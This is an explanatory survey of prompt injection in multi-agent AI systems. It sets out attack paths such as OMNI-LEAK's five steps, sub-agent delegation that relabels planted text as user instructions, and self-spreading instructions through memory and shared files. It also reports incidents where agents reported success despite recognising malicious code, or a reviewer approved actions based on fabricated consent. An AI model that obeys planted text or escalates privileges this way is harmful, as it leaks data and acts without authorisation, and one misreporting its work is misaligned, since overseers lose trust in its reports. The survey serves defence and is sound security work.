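# Prompt injection and permission-boundary violations in multi-agent AI systems

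## Prompt injection, permissions and systems of several agents

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker writes text that the model reads and follows as though it came from the software's user or its operator, the organisation that set the software up. When a model can only write replies, the damage is mostly limited to a bad reply. But many models now run as agents that query databases, execute code and send email, and the same text can trigger those actions. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, report a wide consensus that prompt injection through documents and web pages is the foremost security threat to AI agents.

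Organisations also connect agents so that one passes work to another. This changes the security problem because the agent that reads the attacker's text may not be the one that holds the valuable permissions. For example, an agent that only reads customer complaints can be a security risk if another agent acts on its summaries.

### How one task passes through several agents

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when it carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a web search, a database query or an email service. The software around the model gives it a description of each tool. To call a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and inputs. The software then runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research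 system*, an engineering post from June 2025, defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls each such request a tool invocation and counts reads as well as writes. Including reads is right for this subject because reading is how an attacker's text gets in. The model only issues the request, and ordinary software opens the database, so a check could be placed outside the model.

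In a multi-agent system, several agents pass tasks, results or stored notes to one another. Usually, an agent called the orchestrator divides a task into parts and assigns them to sub-agents. In the research product that Anthropic describes, a lead agent receives the user's question, writes a plan, saves it to a memory store and creates sub-agents. Each sub-agent gets an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on its share of the work. It searches the web with its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and returns its findings. The lead agent reads them, decides whether to create more sub-agents, and finally passes everything to another agent that adds citations. This arrangement beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, which partly explains why companies accept the extra complexity.

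The lead agent sends task descriptions to sub-agents, which send back findings, and most of these messages are prose. A sentence from a web page can reach the lead agent inside a sub-agent's report, where it no longer looks like web content.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

SQL injection is a similar problem that developers have largely solved. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Developers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values so that the database cannot interpret a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns security staff not to assume that the same fix will work for language models.

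A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The operator's instructions, the user's request, a retrieved web page and the model's own earlier reasoning all arrive as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. David C describes a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. The instruction to score and the text of the CV are in the same sequence, so if a candidate hides an instruction in the CV, the model may follow it.

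Developers use role tags to mark whether text comes from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train the model to rank these sources by authority. The model may use a tool's output as information but should not follow instructions in it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but denies that they form a hard security boundary.

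Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation of why the labels are weak. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which role the model assigns to each token. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, so that only the tags differed and the probes could not learn from writing style. They then tested the probes on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the probes gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrongly wrapped in user tags, which shows that the model was going by how the text sounded and not by the tags.

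Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, so the evidence is not limited to one gardening conversation in one open-weight model. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate also rose with the confusion the probes measured, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest. This is a correlation, but it fits the proposed mechanism well and helps explain why an attacker does not need to break the tags.

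David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, because a next-token predictor has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. The premise looks right, but the conclusion is less certain, because a model might still learn the distinction well enough for some purposes. Nobody has yet shown a model that separates data from instructions as reliably as a database engine does.

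Even with a perfect separation, a filter given only a sentence would lack the information to decide whether it is an injection, because that depends on what the user and the operator authorised. Suppose a document contains a sentence asking the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. Chang and colleagues point out that the sentence is content if the user asked for a summary of the document, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

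### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and is modelled on "SQL injection". The programmer Simon Willison popularised it but credits a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining it four months earlier. The early cases were direct injections, in which the attacker typed into the model's input, for instance to make an application reveal its operator's hidden instructions.

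*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. It showed that an attacker with no access to an application could plant text where the application was likely to retrieve it, and so control what the model did for somebody else. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the user. The planted text could be on a public web page, in an email or in a code repository. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on code-completion tools, their own test applications and Bing's chat service, which then ran on GPT-4. The attack on Bing worked even when the text was invisible to the person viewing the page.

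Those models are now outdated, so the demonstrations don't show how often the same attack would succeed against a current model. The route of attack has not changed, however. Greshake and colleagues also foresaw that planted text could spread through an assistant that both reads and sends email, or through a memory that several applications share.

A direct attacker starts with the permissions of their own account. An indirect attacker may have no account, and acts with the permissions of whoever is using the agent when it reads the injected text.

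Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection in that a user tries to get a model to produce material that its safety training is meant to prevent. Willison (2024) objected to people using the two terms interchangeably. In his wording, as reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, "prompt injection" refers only to attacks that work by joining untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaks target the model's own safety filters. Usage is not settled. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that the standard threat catalogues from OWASP and MITRE both file jailbreaking under prompt injection, and that vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean.

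Emailing a file to a colleague is not harmful in itself, so a safety filter has no reason to block it. A model that resists every jailbreak could therefore still email the file to the wrong person because it followed an instruction on a web page.

### Permissions and the confused deputy

A permission boundary is the limit on what an agent, or the person it acts for, may read or do. *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) gives an exact notation for this. A privilege is a pair (*o*, *r*), an operation and the resource it applies to, such as reading the salary table. Each person or program *p* has a set of privileges, Priv(*p*), and the boundary is the edge of that set. Privilege escalation means gaining the use of a privilege outside one's own set. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies issued joint guidance that names privilege escalation among the risks of agents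 (CISA, 2026). Least privilege is the rule that each component should hold only the permissions its task requires, so that an attacker who misleads it gains less.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes identity, from authorization, which decides whether a particular action is allowed. An agent with a valid credential can still lack authorization to perform an action on behalf of the person it is working for.

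Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes the classic case of that gap, which did not involve AI. He tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user learned the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX, and supplied that name. Because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, the operating system allowed the debugging output to overwrite the billing information.

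In Gallo's terms, a confused deputy exists when a user *U* lacks a privilege (*o*, *r*), a deputy *D* has it, *U* sends *D* a request, and *D* exercises the privilege as a result. The compiler case meets all four conditions, even though no one stole a password and the operating system applied its rule correctly.

Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the name SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had a right to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but that was not the only sensitive file. Meanwhile the rules on which program could open which file had grown to include fourteen logical "and"s and "or"s.

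In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from its own installation and from whoever ran it, but no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

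Agents closely parallel this case because they hold permissions from their operator and user while reading text by third parties. In an indirect injection, the attacker sends no request but plants text that serves as one if the model treats it as an instruction. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", arguing that engineers can repair an ordinary deputy but cannot fully repair this one. Hardy's remedy remains an option for language models, however, because it changed which authority was attached to requests and did not depend on the compiler judging them better.

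### A company with two sub-agents

The example used throughout follows a test system in *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) that is modelled on common industry designs. A company gives its staff an orchestrator, which directs two sub-agents. The database agent turns questions in plain English into database queries and returns the answers, and the notification agent sends email. All staff may read some tables, such as the list of who works in which department. Only cleared staff may read tables that hold sensitive records, such as social security numbers.

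Suppose a manager with clearance asks which department a colleague works in and wants the answer emailed to the team. The orchestrator passes the question to the database agent, which writes a query, reads the open table and returns the answer. The orchestrator then tells the notification agent what to send and to whom. Only the orchestrator has information about both sub-agents.

In the system that Naik and colleagues built, the database agent has the privileges of the person using the orchestrator. When an uncleared employee asks, the agent cannot fetch the restricted tables or even learn that they exist, however the request is worded. But when a cleared manager asks, the agent can reach everything the manager can. The unrestricted tables may contain text from almost anyone, including a junior employee with the right to add rows or a customer whose complaint company software files automatically.

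The company has two failures to prevent, and either can happen alone. The first is an outsider steering an action, where an outsider is anyone other than the user and the operator, including a colleague. For example, a planted sentence might make the notification agent send a false alarm to the whole staff without exposing any restricted record. The second is data reaching someone not cleared for it, which can happen without an attacker. The manager might ask for a salary summary, and the orchestrator might have it mailed to a list that includes uncleared staff. Preventing the false alarm depends on where the instruction came from, while preventing the misdirected summary depends on where the data is going.

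Whoever secures this system would sensibly start by tracing how a planted instruction could travel from one agent to the next, and then how a restricted record could reach someone without access to it. They can then choose whether the agents or the platform they run on should enforce the rules. Next, they have to set permissions, decide how one agent passes them to another, keep untrusted text out of the agents' instructions, and label data so that software can block forbidden flows. They then have to test the defences against someone trying to beat them, and arrange who approves risky actions, how to withdraw access and what to do after a breach. The last task is to judge how much of this the evidence supports.

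## Tracing how a planted instruction moves from agent to agent

Before an attack, a company can map where a planted instruction could travel through its system. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) treat a multi-agent system as a directed graph, with each agent as a point and an arrow from one agent to another when the first passes text to the second. For a security review, the graph also needs to show where outside text enters, where agents save text, and what actions their tools perform.

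### Mapping the company's system

The procedure has four steps:

1. List every source of untrusted content, which is anything an agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written.
2. Mark every agent that reads one of those sources.
3. Mark every agent that receives text from a marked agent, either in a message or through a store that both use. Repeat this step until it adds no more agents.
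4. List every action that a marked agent can take, and whose permissions it uses.

*M*₀ is the set of agents that read untrusted content directly, and each repetition of the third step gives *M*ₖ₊₁ = *M*ₖ ∪ {agents that receive text from an agent in *M*ₖ}. In a system of *n* agents, the set stops growing after at most *n* − 1 repetitions. If the map is complete, planted text can trigger only actions that at least one agent in the final set can take.

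The map below covers the company's orchestrator, database agent and notification agent. Its last row applies only if the company later gives the orchestrator a memory.

| Untrusted content | First reader | Agents that hear next | Actions at the end of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer complaints filed in an open table | Database agent | Orchestrator, then notification agent | Email to staff; more queries with the user's privileges |
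| Rows that junior employees add | Database agent | Orchestrator, then notification agent | The same |
| Text that a user pastes in, such as a forwarded email | Orchestrator | Both sub-agents | The same |
| Notes saved in earlier sessions | Orchestrator | Both sub-agents | The same, possibly with another user's privileges |

All three agents end up marked. The notification agent is at the end of every path, although a review of that agent alone would find no way in for an attacker because it reads nothing from outside the company. The orchestrator and the database agent also form a loop. After the database agent answers, the orchestrator can send it another query, so text from the first answer can influence the second query. OMNI-LEAK, the attack that Naik and colleagues tested on this design, depends on that loop.

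The map is deliberately pessimistic, since a marked agent may well ignore the planted text. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, defend this approach by arguing that no general procedure can determine whether a given text influenced a model's later decisions. They make an exception when ordinary software reads a file and passes on only a bounded result, such as an error code. If the company's database agent could return only a department name from a fixed list, its arrow to the orchestrator would carry almost nothing an attacker could use. It therefore helps to label the arrows that carry free text.

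Saved files are easy to miss. Zha and Wang wrote a program that searches an agent framework's source code for files and stores whose contents later reach the model. It found 31 in three open-source frameworks, and the agents could write to all 31. Another company's agents are even harder to map. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a compromise can spread from an outside agent along a route that the receiving organisation can neither see nor control. It is safest to list such an agent in the first column, as a source of untrusted content.

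### Why agents that each pass can fail together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent three capabilities together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's text, fetch private data and send it out. Willison advises people who combine tools from different sources to avoid giving an agent all three. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

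Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it also includes changes such as deleting a record.

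Suppose the company applies the rule to each agent in the cleared manager's session. The database agent reads rows that outsiders wrote and can reach restricted tables, so it has A and B. It lacks C if its queries are read-only. The notification agent sends email, so it has C. The orchestrator's only tools are its sub-agents, so it seems to have none of the three properties. All three agents pass, but the system as a whole has A, B and C, and the orchestrator carries text between the agents that have them.

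Let *P*(*a*) be the set of properties that agent *a* has. The agent-by-agent test checks that |*P*(*a*)| ≤ 2 for each agent, but it should instead check that the union of these sets across all the agents that the same text can reach has at most two members.

Meta's wording allows the weaker reading. Meta counts properties per session and describes a new session as one with a fresh context window. Sub-agents usually start with a fresh window, so a developer could count properties separately for each one. But the orchestrator writes the task that goes into that window, and the task may contain planted text. Meta also describes the aim as stopping an attack from completing the path from A to B to C, which supports counting along the whole path.

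The company could pass the stricter test by removing any one property. It could keep outsiders' text out of sessions with clearance, limit sessions that read complaints to the open tables, or have a person approve each email. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration mid-session if the change is one-way. For example, the company could disable email for the rest of a session once the database agent has queried a restricted table.

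Neither test reliably catches the false alarm to the whole staff, which requires no private data. An agent with only A and C satisfies Meta's rule, and Meta expects an injection there to have no meaningful impact. That is too optimistic for an agent that can email everyone, unless the company counts its staff mailing list as a sensitive system. Meta does say the rule targets the most serious consequences and doesn't replace least privilege. The fourth step of the map usefully supplements both tests because it lists the mass email whether or not private data is involved.

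### Reports that steer an orchestrator

Sub-agents send the orchestrator status reports, such as error messages, along with their findings. Orchestrators are useful partly because they adapt when a step fails. Triedman and colleagues exploited this by planting false error reports that made a harmful step look like the way to finish the user's task. The attack can succeed even if the agent that reads the planted text only passes on the "error", because the orchestrator may then assign the harmful step to another agent that has the permissions for it.

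The tests covered three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. These models date from 2024, so the rates don't describe current models. In the main test, the user asked the system to open a malicious web page, and an attack counted as successful if the system ran the attacker's code. The reported success rates, averaged across models, were 45–64% depending on the orchestrator. Individual combinations of model and orchestrator ranged from 2% to 100%. The reported averages for AutoGen look too low, since the paper's model-by-model figures for AutoGen's three orchestrators average 67–77%.

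Older injection templates succeeded against the same systems in only 0–1% of runs. GPT-4o never carried out a direct request to run such code, yet systems built on it ran the code in 58–90% of the web-page attacks. The comparison with older injections is less conclusive than it looks, because it covers only three known templates and others might have worked better. The comparison with direct requests is stronger evidence that a model's refusals don't protect a system built from several copies of it.

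An agent's refusal or warning helps only if it reaches the other agents and they act on it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then had the code run. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the code, but a file-reading agent wrote it instead and a third agent executed it.

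### Tasks that gain authority when an agent delegates or saves them

An orchestrator can also give planted text more authority than it had. This happens in the harness, the software that assembles what a model reads and runs its tools. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks the text in a model's context by authority, with tool text lowest, user text above it and system text highest. The paper calls it instruction privilege escalation when the harness presents content at a higher level than the one at which it first entered.

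Ordinary delegation can give a planted instruction the user's authority. A main agent reads a file, which is labeled as tool output, and uses it to write a task for a sub-agent. The harness then labels that task as a user message. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, models judged text by its style and neglected its label. Here, the sub-agent can go wrong even when it follows the label, because the label wrongly names the user as the source.

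He et al. tested six coding harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode. They set 13 harmful objectives, such as stealing a key or deleting a database, and placed the attack in a project that the user had asked the agent to set up. When they planted instructions directly, using three known methods, most attacks failed. None succeeded against Claude Code, Codex or Kimi. Gemini CLI did worst, with one method reaching seven objectives. When the planted task went through a sub-agent, the attacks reached all 13 objectives on all six harnesses.

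They allowed up to ten attempts per objective, so the perfect score shows that the attack can succeed but not how reliably. Without a reviewer, the success rate per attempt ranged from about 32% on Claude Code to 100% on Codex.

Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code also offer automatic permission review, in which a second model checks whether each proposed action fits what the user asked for. No direct attack succeeded with review on, but Claude Code and Codex had already resisted all of them without it. On Qwen Code, the reviewer blocked the only direct attack that had worked before. Delegated versions of all 13 objectives still succeeded on all three harnesses. In one Codex run, the reviewer rated an action as high risk but allowed it because the user appeared to have approved it. The main agent had written that approval itself after reading the attacker's file. Review adds little protection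 in such cases because the reviewer relies on the same false record as the main agent.

Saving a task can have the same effect as delegating it. Some harnesses let an agent set a long-term goal or schedule a task for later, and then present the saved text as a user message. He and colleagues tested four such features across three harnesses and again reached all 13 objectives with each feature. The delay between reading the file and acting on it would also make such an attack harder to trace.

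More recent results for single agents look much better. Willison reports that in a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's automatic mode. He et al. tested the older Opus 4.8, so their rates may not apply to these models. But Opus 4.8 also resisted every direct attack they tried. A low success rate for direct attacks is therefore poor evidence about delegated ones, and it would help buyers of multi-agent products to know which kind the vendor tested.

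The company's orchestrator has the same weakness if its harness labels tasks as user messages. A complaint could influence the orchestrator's summary, which could then become the notification agent's instructions. This is boundary laundering, in which one agent's untrusted data becomes the next agent's trusted instruction.

### Peer messages, shared memory and instructions that spread

In some systems without an orchestrator, agents send messages to one another or work on the same files. Planted text can spread through these systems if each agent that adopts it passes it on. Researchers demonstrated this on earlier models. Morris II, a worm by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, spread through simulated email assistants and extracted confidential data. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi also tried a filter that compared each outgoing email with the earlier ones in the thread. In Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection*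 (2024), self-copying text led systems running GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time, according to Triedman and colleagues. Work from 2026 uses newer models and more realistic software, and its results vary widely.

The most reassuring results come from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They had six agents work on a shared coding project and gave one of them an idea to spread by direct message. An agent counted as converted only if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end. Advocacy of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, spread more easily. Few agents adopted an idea when the first agent could contact only one other. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them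 almost completely immune, and Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". However, they put the idea in the first agent's instructions, so their rates don't account for whether an outsider's text could persuade that agent.

Warnings were much less effective in *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested attacks on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source personal agent, in 2,250 trials across five models. An attack counted as a success only if the instruction survived a restart, triggered a harmful action and appeared in the agent's later messages to others. Attacks succeeded in 63% of trials overall, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. In separate tests, the instruction travelled up to five hops, the most the experiment allowed.

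Zhang and colleagues tested warnings that OpenClaw users had published. The strictest cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37% on the four models they used for this test. The result probably differs from that in *Mind Viruses* partly because planted text in OpenClaw could enter the same file as the warning, and the model then gave both equal authority. The two studies also used different models, so they can't establish how much a warning helps in general.

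Controls outside the model worked better, but their effect depended on which step they blocked. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the commands that agents could run, the harmful actions stopped, but agents still passed the instruction on at nearly the same rate (70%, against 76% without the restriction). Running all the tools in a sandbox, a temporary container that discards its changes, reduced every measure to zero. OpenClaw included this option, but none of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could analyse enabled it. Many of those files were templates or backups, so the rate among running systems may differ.

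Memory extends a path over time. Zha and Wang describe the dangerous sequence as

*W*(*f*, *t*₁) ≺ *R*(*f*, *t*₂) ≺ *A*(*t*₃),

where an agent writes untrusted text to a file *f*, a model later reads the file, and an agent then takes a high-risk action. Each step may be within the agent's permissions. In their tests, one message led to three-hop chains, including a chain across different frameworks, without any further human action. A restricted agent also got a more powerful one to execute code, which is exactly the kind of privilege escalation that the company has to prevent.

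Zha and Wang found that disabling messages stopped the instruction from spreading but let it persist, while disabling file writes stopped it from persisting but let it spread. Disabling both stopped the attack but left the agent unable to do its normal work. They propose instead that a model should not be shown a file containing untrusted text while the model can still take high-risk actions. Their full defence, which adds further checks, stopped every attack they had demonstrated in the one framework where they tried it. They report that normal work continued, but give no figures for delays or for legitimate actions that the defence blocked.

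The same sequence could occur at the company if the orchestrator kept notes between sessions. On Monday, a junior employee's session might read a planted row and save a summary of it. On Thursday, a cleared manager's session might load that summary, and the agents would then act with the manager's privileges. A map of either session alone would not show the full path from the planted row to those actions.

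A planted instruction can spread between agents that don't share a memory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that had private memories and no direct contact, but whose users exchanged ordinary files. Each of the 36 test settings had 3 to 12 assistants and began with one planted file. On average, the attacker's goal reached the memories of 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In a larger simulation with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single file accounted for 22 of 30 infections over 41 time steps. Clearing the assistants' memories wouldn't have ended that outbreak, because the next person to open the file could have started it again.

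The main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* relied on an outside server the attacker controlled, so a list of permitted destinations would block that version. An off-the-shelf classifier that checked memories before the assistants saved them flagged all the infected ones and 4 of 24 harmless ones, but it was tested only on the main attack template. Stronger models also made the attack more expensive to develop. Finding a version that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 test jobs, and the researchers abandoned a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. A well-funded attacker might have continued, so the failure isn't evidence that Grok 4.6 is immune.

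### Evidence from live systems

Planted instructions are already common on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that Riegler and Gautam found 506 posts there with injections aimed at AI readers within 72 hours. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed, and because Moltbook is meant for agents to read, its rate can't be assumed to hold for ordinary websites. The same paper cites an OpenAI report that self-copying injections emerged while the company was training its models against attacks. These injections spread through email, files and Slack messages, but OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools.

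Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, looked for public evidence of a much larger attack, in which a dormant instruction reaches many agents and a later message makes them all cause damage. He found separate demonstrations of the attack's parts but no documented case of the whole attack as of August 5, 2026. This gives some reassurance about the most extreme scenario, but little about short paths through two or three agents, which researchers have already demonstrated in commercial products.

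Willison describes one such path through Antigravity, Google's programming tool, which the security company PromptArmor demonstrated in November 2025. The main agent read a web page that posed as a technical guide, collected passwords and code from the user's files, and had a browser sub-agent send them to an outside site. Antigravity restricted which files the agent could open, but the agent got around this by using a different tool. Antigravity also restricted which sites the browser could visit, but the default list of permitted sites included one that anyone could use to record incoming data. On a map, the main agent would have had A and B, and the sub-agent would have supplied C.

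ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use to manage support requests, had a similar problem the same month. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed that text planted in a record could lead a harmless agent to recruit a more powerful one, which could then read or change other records and send email. By default, ServiceNow's agents could discover one another and belonged to the same team. They also acted with the privileges of the user who started the task, not those of the person who planted the text. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection switched on. ServiceNow said the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation, so the default connections between agents remain until someone removes them.

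Built-in protection did better in a test of Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked multi-agent applications through their ordinary chat interface. They identified the sub-agents behind the orchestrator, sent them messages, extracted their instructions and called their tools with attacker-chosen inputs. They found no flaw in Bedrock itself, and its guardrail against prompt attacks stopped these attacks when they enabled it. As with OpenClaw's sandbox, the developer had to turn the guardrail on.

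## Tracing how private data reaches someone without access to it

A database can apply its access rules correctly and still be the source of a leak. When the company's cleared manager asks a question, the database checks whether the manager may read the table, but not who will read the answer afterwards.

Before releasing a record, the database checks that the user is allowed to read it. A leak happens when the record reaches someone who isn't. In most ordinary software, a programmer has already decided who can receive the record, and often it is only that same user, looking at a screen. Agents choose the recipients while they work, by writing an email address, a message to another agent or a note that somebody else's session will load.

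### How OMNI-LEAK passes a working access check

The attack by Naik and colleagues has five steps:

1. Someone without clearance puts text into an open table, in a field meant for department names.
2. A cleared user asks an ordinary question that makes the database agent read that field.
3. The database agent follows the planted text and fetches social security numbers from the restricted table. The database allows this because the user is cleared.
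4. The database agent returns the numbers to the orchestrator, along with a request to email them.
5. The orchestrator passes the request to the notification agent, which emails the numbers to the attacker.

Every step uses a permission that somebody legitimately holds. The attacker never queries the restricted table, so further limiting what the attacker's account can read would not prevent the leak.

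The test database had one open table and one restricted table, and came in three versions, with 5, 20 and 100 rows per table. Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in two forms, depending on whether the attacker knew the layout of the restricted table. They paired these with five ordinary questions and repeated every combination ten times, which gave 3,000 runs (10 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 10) for each of five models. An attack counted as successful only if the correct numbers arrived at the attacker's address.

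Their main measure is the expected number of queries per successful attack,

*E* = ⌈total runs ÷ successful runs⌉,

so *E* = 20 means that about one question in 20 caused a leak. Each figure below comes from 500 runs, and "none" means that no attack succeeded.

| Model | *E* if the attacker knows the layout (5, 20, 100 rows) | *E* if the attacker doesn't (5, 20, 100 rows) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6, 4, 6 | 7, 7, 9 |
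| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17, 17, 9 | 18, 20, 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23, 17, 18 | 42, 34, 56 |
| o4-mini | 500, none, none | none, none, none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none, none, none | none, none, none |

A few entries differ between the paper's tables. For example, the 9 for GPT-4.1 mini is 13 in another table. The ranking of the models is the same either way.

All the models except Claude Sonnet 4 leaked data, although o4-mini did so only once in 3,000 runs. Naik and colleagues conclude that hiding the table layout adds little protection. That fits most of the results, but GPT-4.1 leaked about half as often or less when the attacker didn't know the layout. Database size had no consistent effect on how often the attack worked, but larger databases lost more data because a successful attack took the whole column of 5, 20 or 100 numbers.

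Naik and colleagues also measured how often the system answered the user's question correctly. Accuracy was 92–100% without an attack and 62–95% with planted text in the table. Many failed attacks therefore still made the answer wrong, which gives a company a chance to notice the problem.

Naik and colleagues calculate that even a leak rate of 1 in 500 could expose a 100-person company within five days. This assumes that all 100 people are cleared, that each asks one question a day, and that every question touches the planted row. If only ten people are cleared, the same reasoning gives 50 days. Both figures are averages, and the chance of at least one leak in 500 independent queries is 1 − (499/500)⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%.

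Adding agents changed how often data leaked, but not in a consistent direction. Naik and colleagues also tested a database agent alone and an orchestrator with only a database agent. Neither system could send email, so the attacker tried to copy the restricted data into the open table instead. When the attacker didn't know the layout, adding the orchestrator made GPT-4.1 leak roughly three to five times as often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked slightly less often. Adding report and calendar agents to the full system produced no clear trend. A company can't predict its system's leak rate by testing the database agent alone.

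Claude Sonnet 4's clean record also depended on the route. When the attacker knew the layout and aimed to copy data into the open table, the model leaked data about once every 9–15 queries. Naik and colleagues suggest that its training covered phishing, which helped it recognize a strange email address as a sign of an attack, but they did not test this. A read-only database account would have prevented the copying regardless of what the model did.

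Combining a resistant model with a weaker one gave poor protection. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the other agents, the system leaked about once every 6–16 queries. GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted instruction, and the orchestrator received a version with no obvious sign of an attack.

All five models date from 2025, so these rates are not estimates for current models. The tests used the same ten attacks against every model, and an attacker who kept revising them might have succeeded more often against Claude Sonnet 4. The path the data takes depends on permissions and connections, which don't improve when a company installs a newer model.

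### Leaks through ordinary requests and messages

An outsider can sometimes get private data by asking for help with a harmless-looking task. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested personal agents that held other people's secrets. In one attack, the outsider invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, and the agent writes down someone's diagnosis. In another, the outsider asks the agent to clean up a list of true and false records, and the entries it declines to delete reveal which records are true.

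The agents had instructions to check identity and consent before answering a request for information. Under those instructions, earlier attacks extracted only 1.9–3.0% of the private items, while the new attacks extracted 43.8–75.6%. The agents didn't recognise the tasks as requests for information, so they never started the checks.

Leaks also happen by accident. An orchestrator that delegates a task has to decide how much background to include, and sending everything is easiest. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a medical scheduling agent that leaked nothing in its appointment confirmation but included the patient's complete medical record in its message to a verification agent.

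To measure this, they ran 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work on five models from 2024. A typical scenario held 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three. They counted a leak whenever an unneeded field appeared. Final answers leaked in 27.2% of runs, shared memory in 46.7%, and messages between agents in 68.8%. When a single agent did the same tasks, final answers leaked in 43.2% of runs. Splitting the work among agents therefore reduced leaks in final answers but spread more private data inside the system.

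In 41.7% of all runs in *AgentLeak*, private data appeared in a message or memory but not in the final answer. An audit of final answers would therefore miss about 60% of the runs that leaked. *AgentLeak* incorrectly presents the 41.7% as the share of violations that such an audit would miss. Attacks made little difference to how often messages leaked private data. The rate was 69.3% in runs without an attacker and 66.3% in runs with the strongest attacks.

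These rates are now out of date, and they use a strict standard that counts passing an unneeded field to another agent as a leak, even if no unauthorised person ever reads it. For the company, that is closer to needless exposure than to disclosure. Withholding unneeded data still matters, because an attacker can't trick an agent into emailing a salary table it never received.

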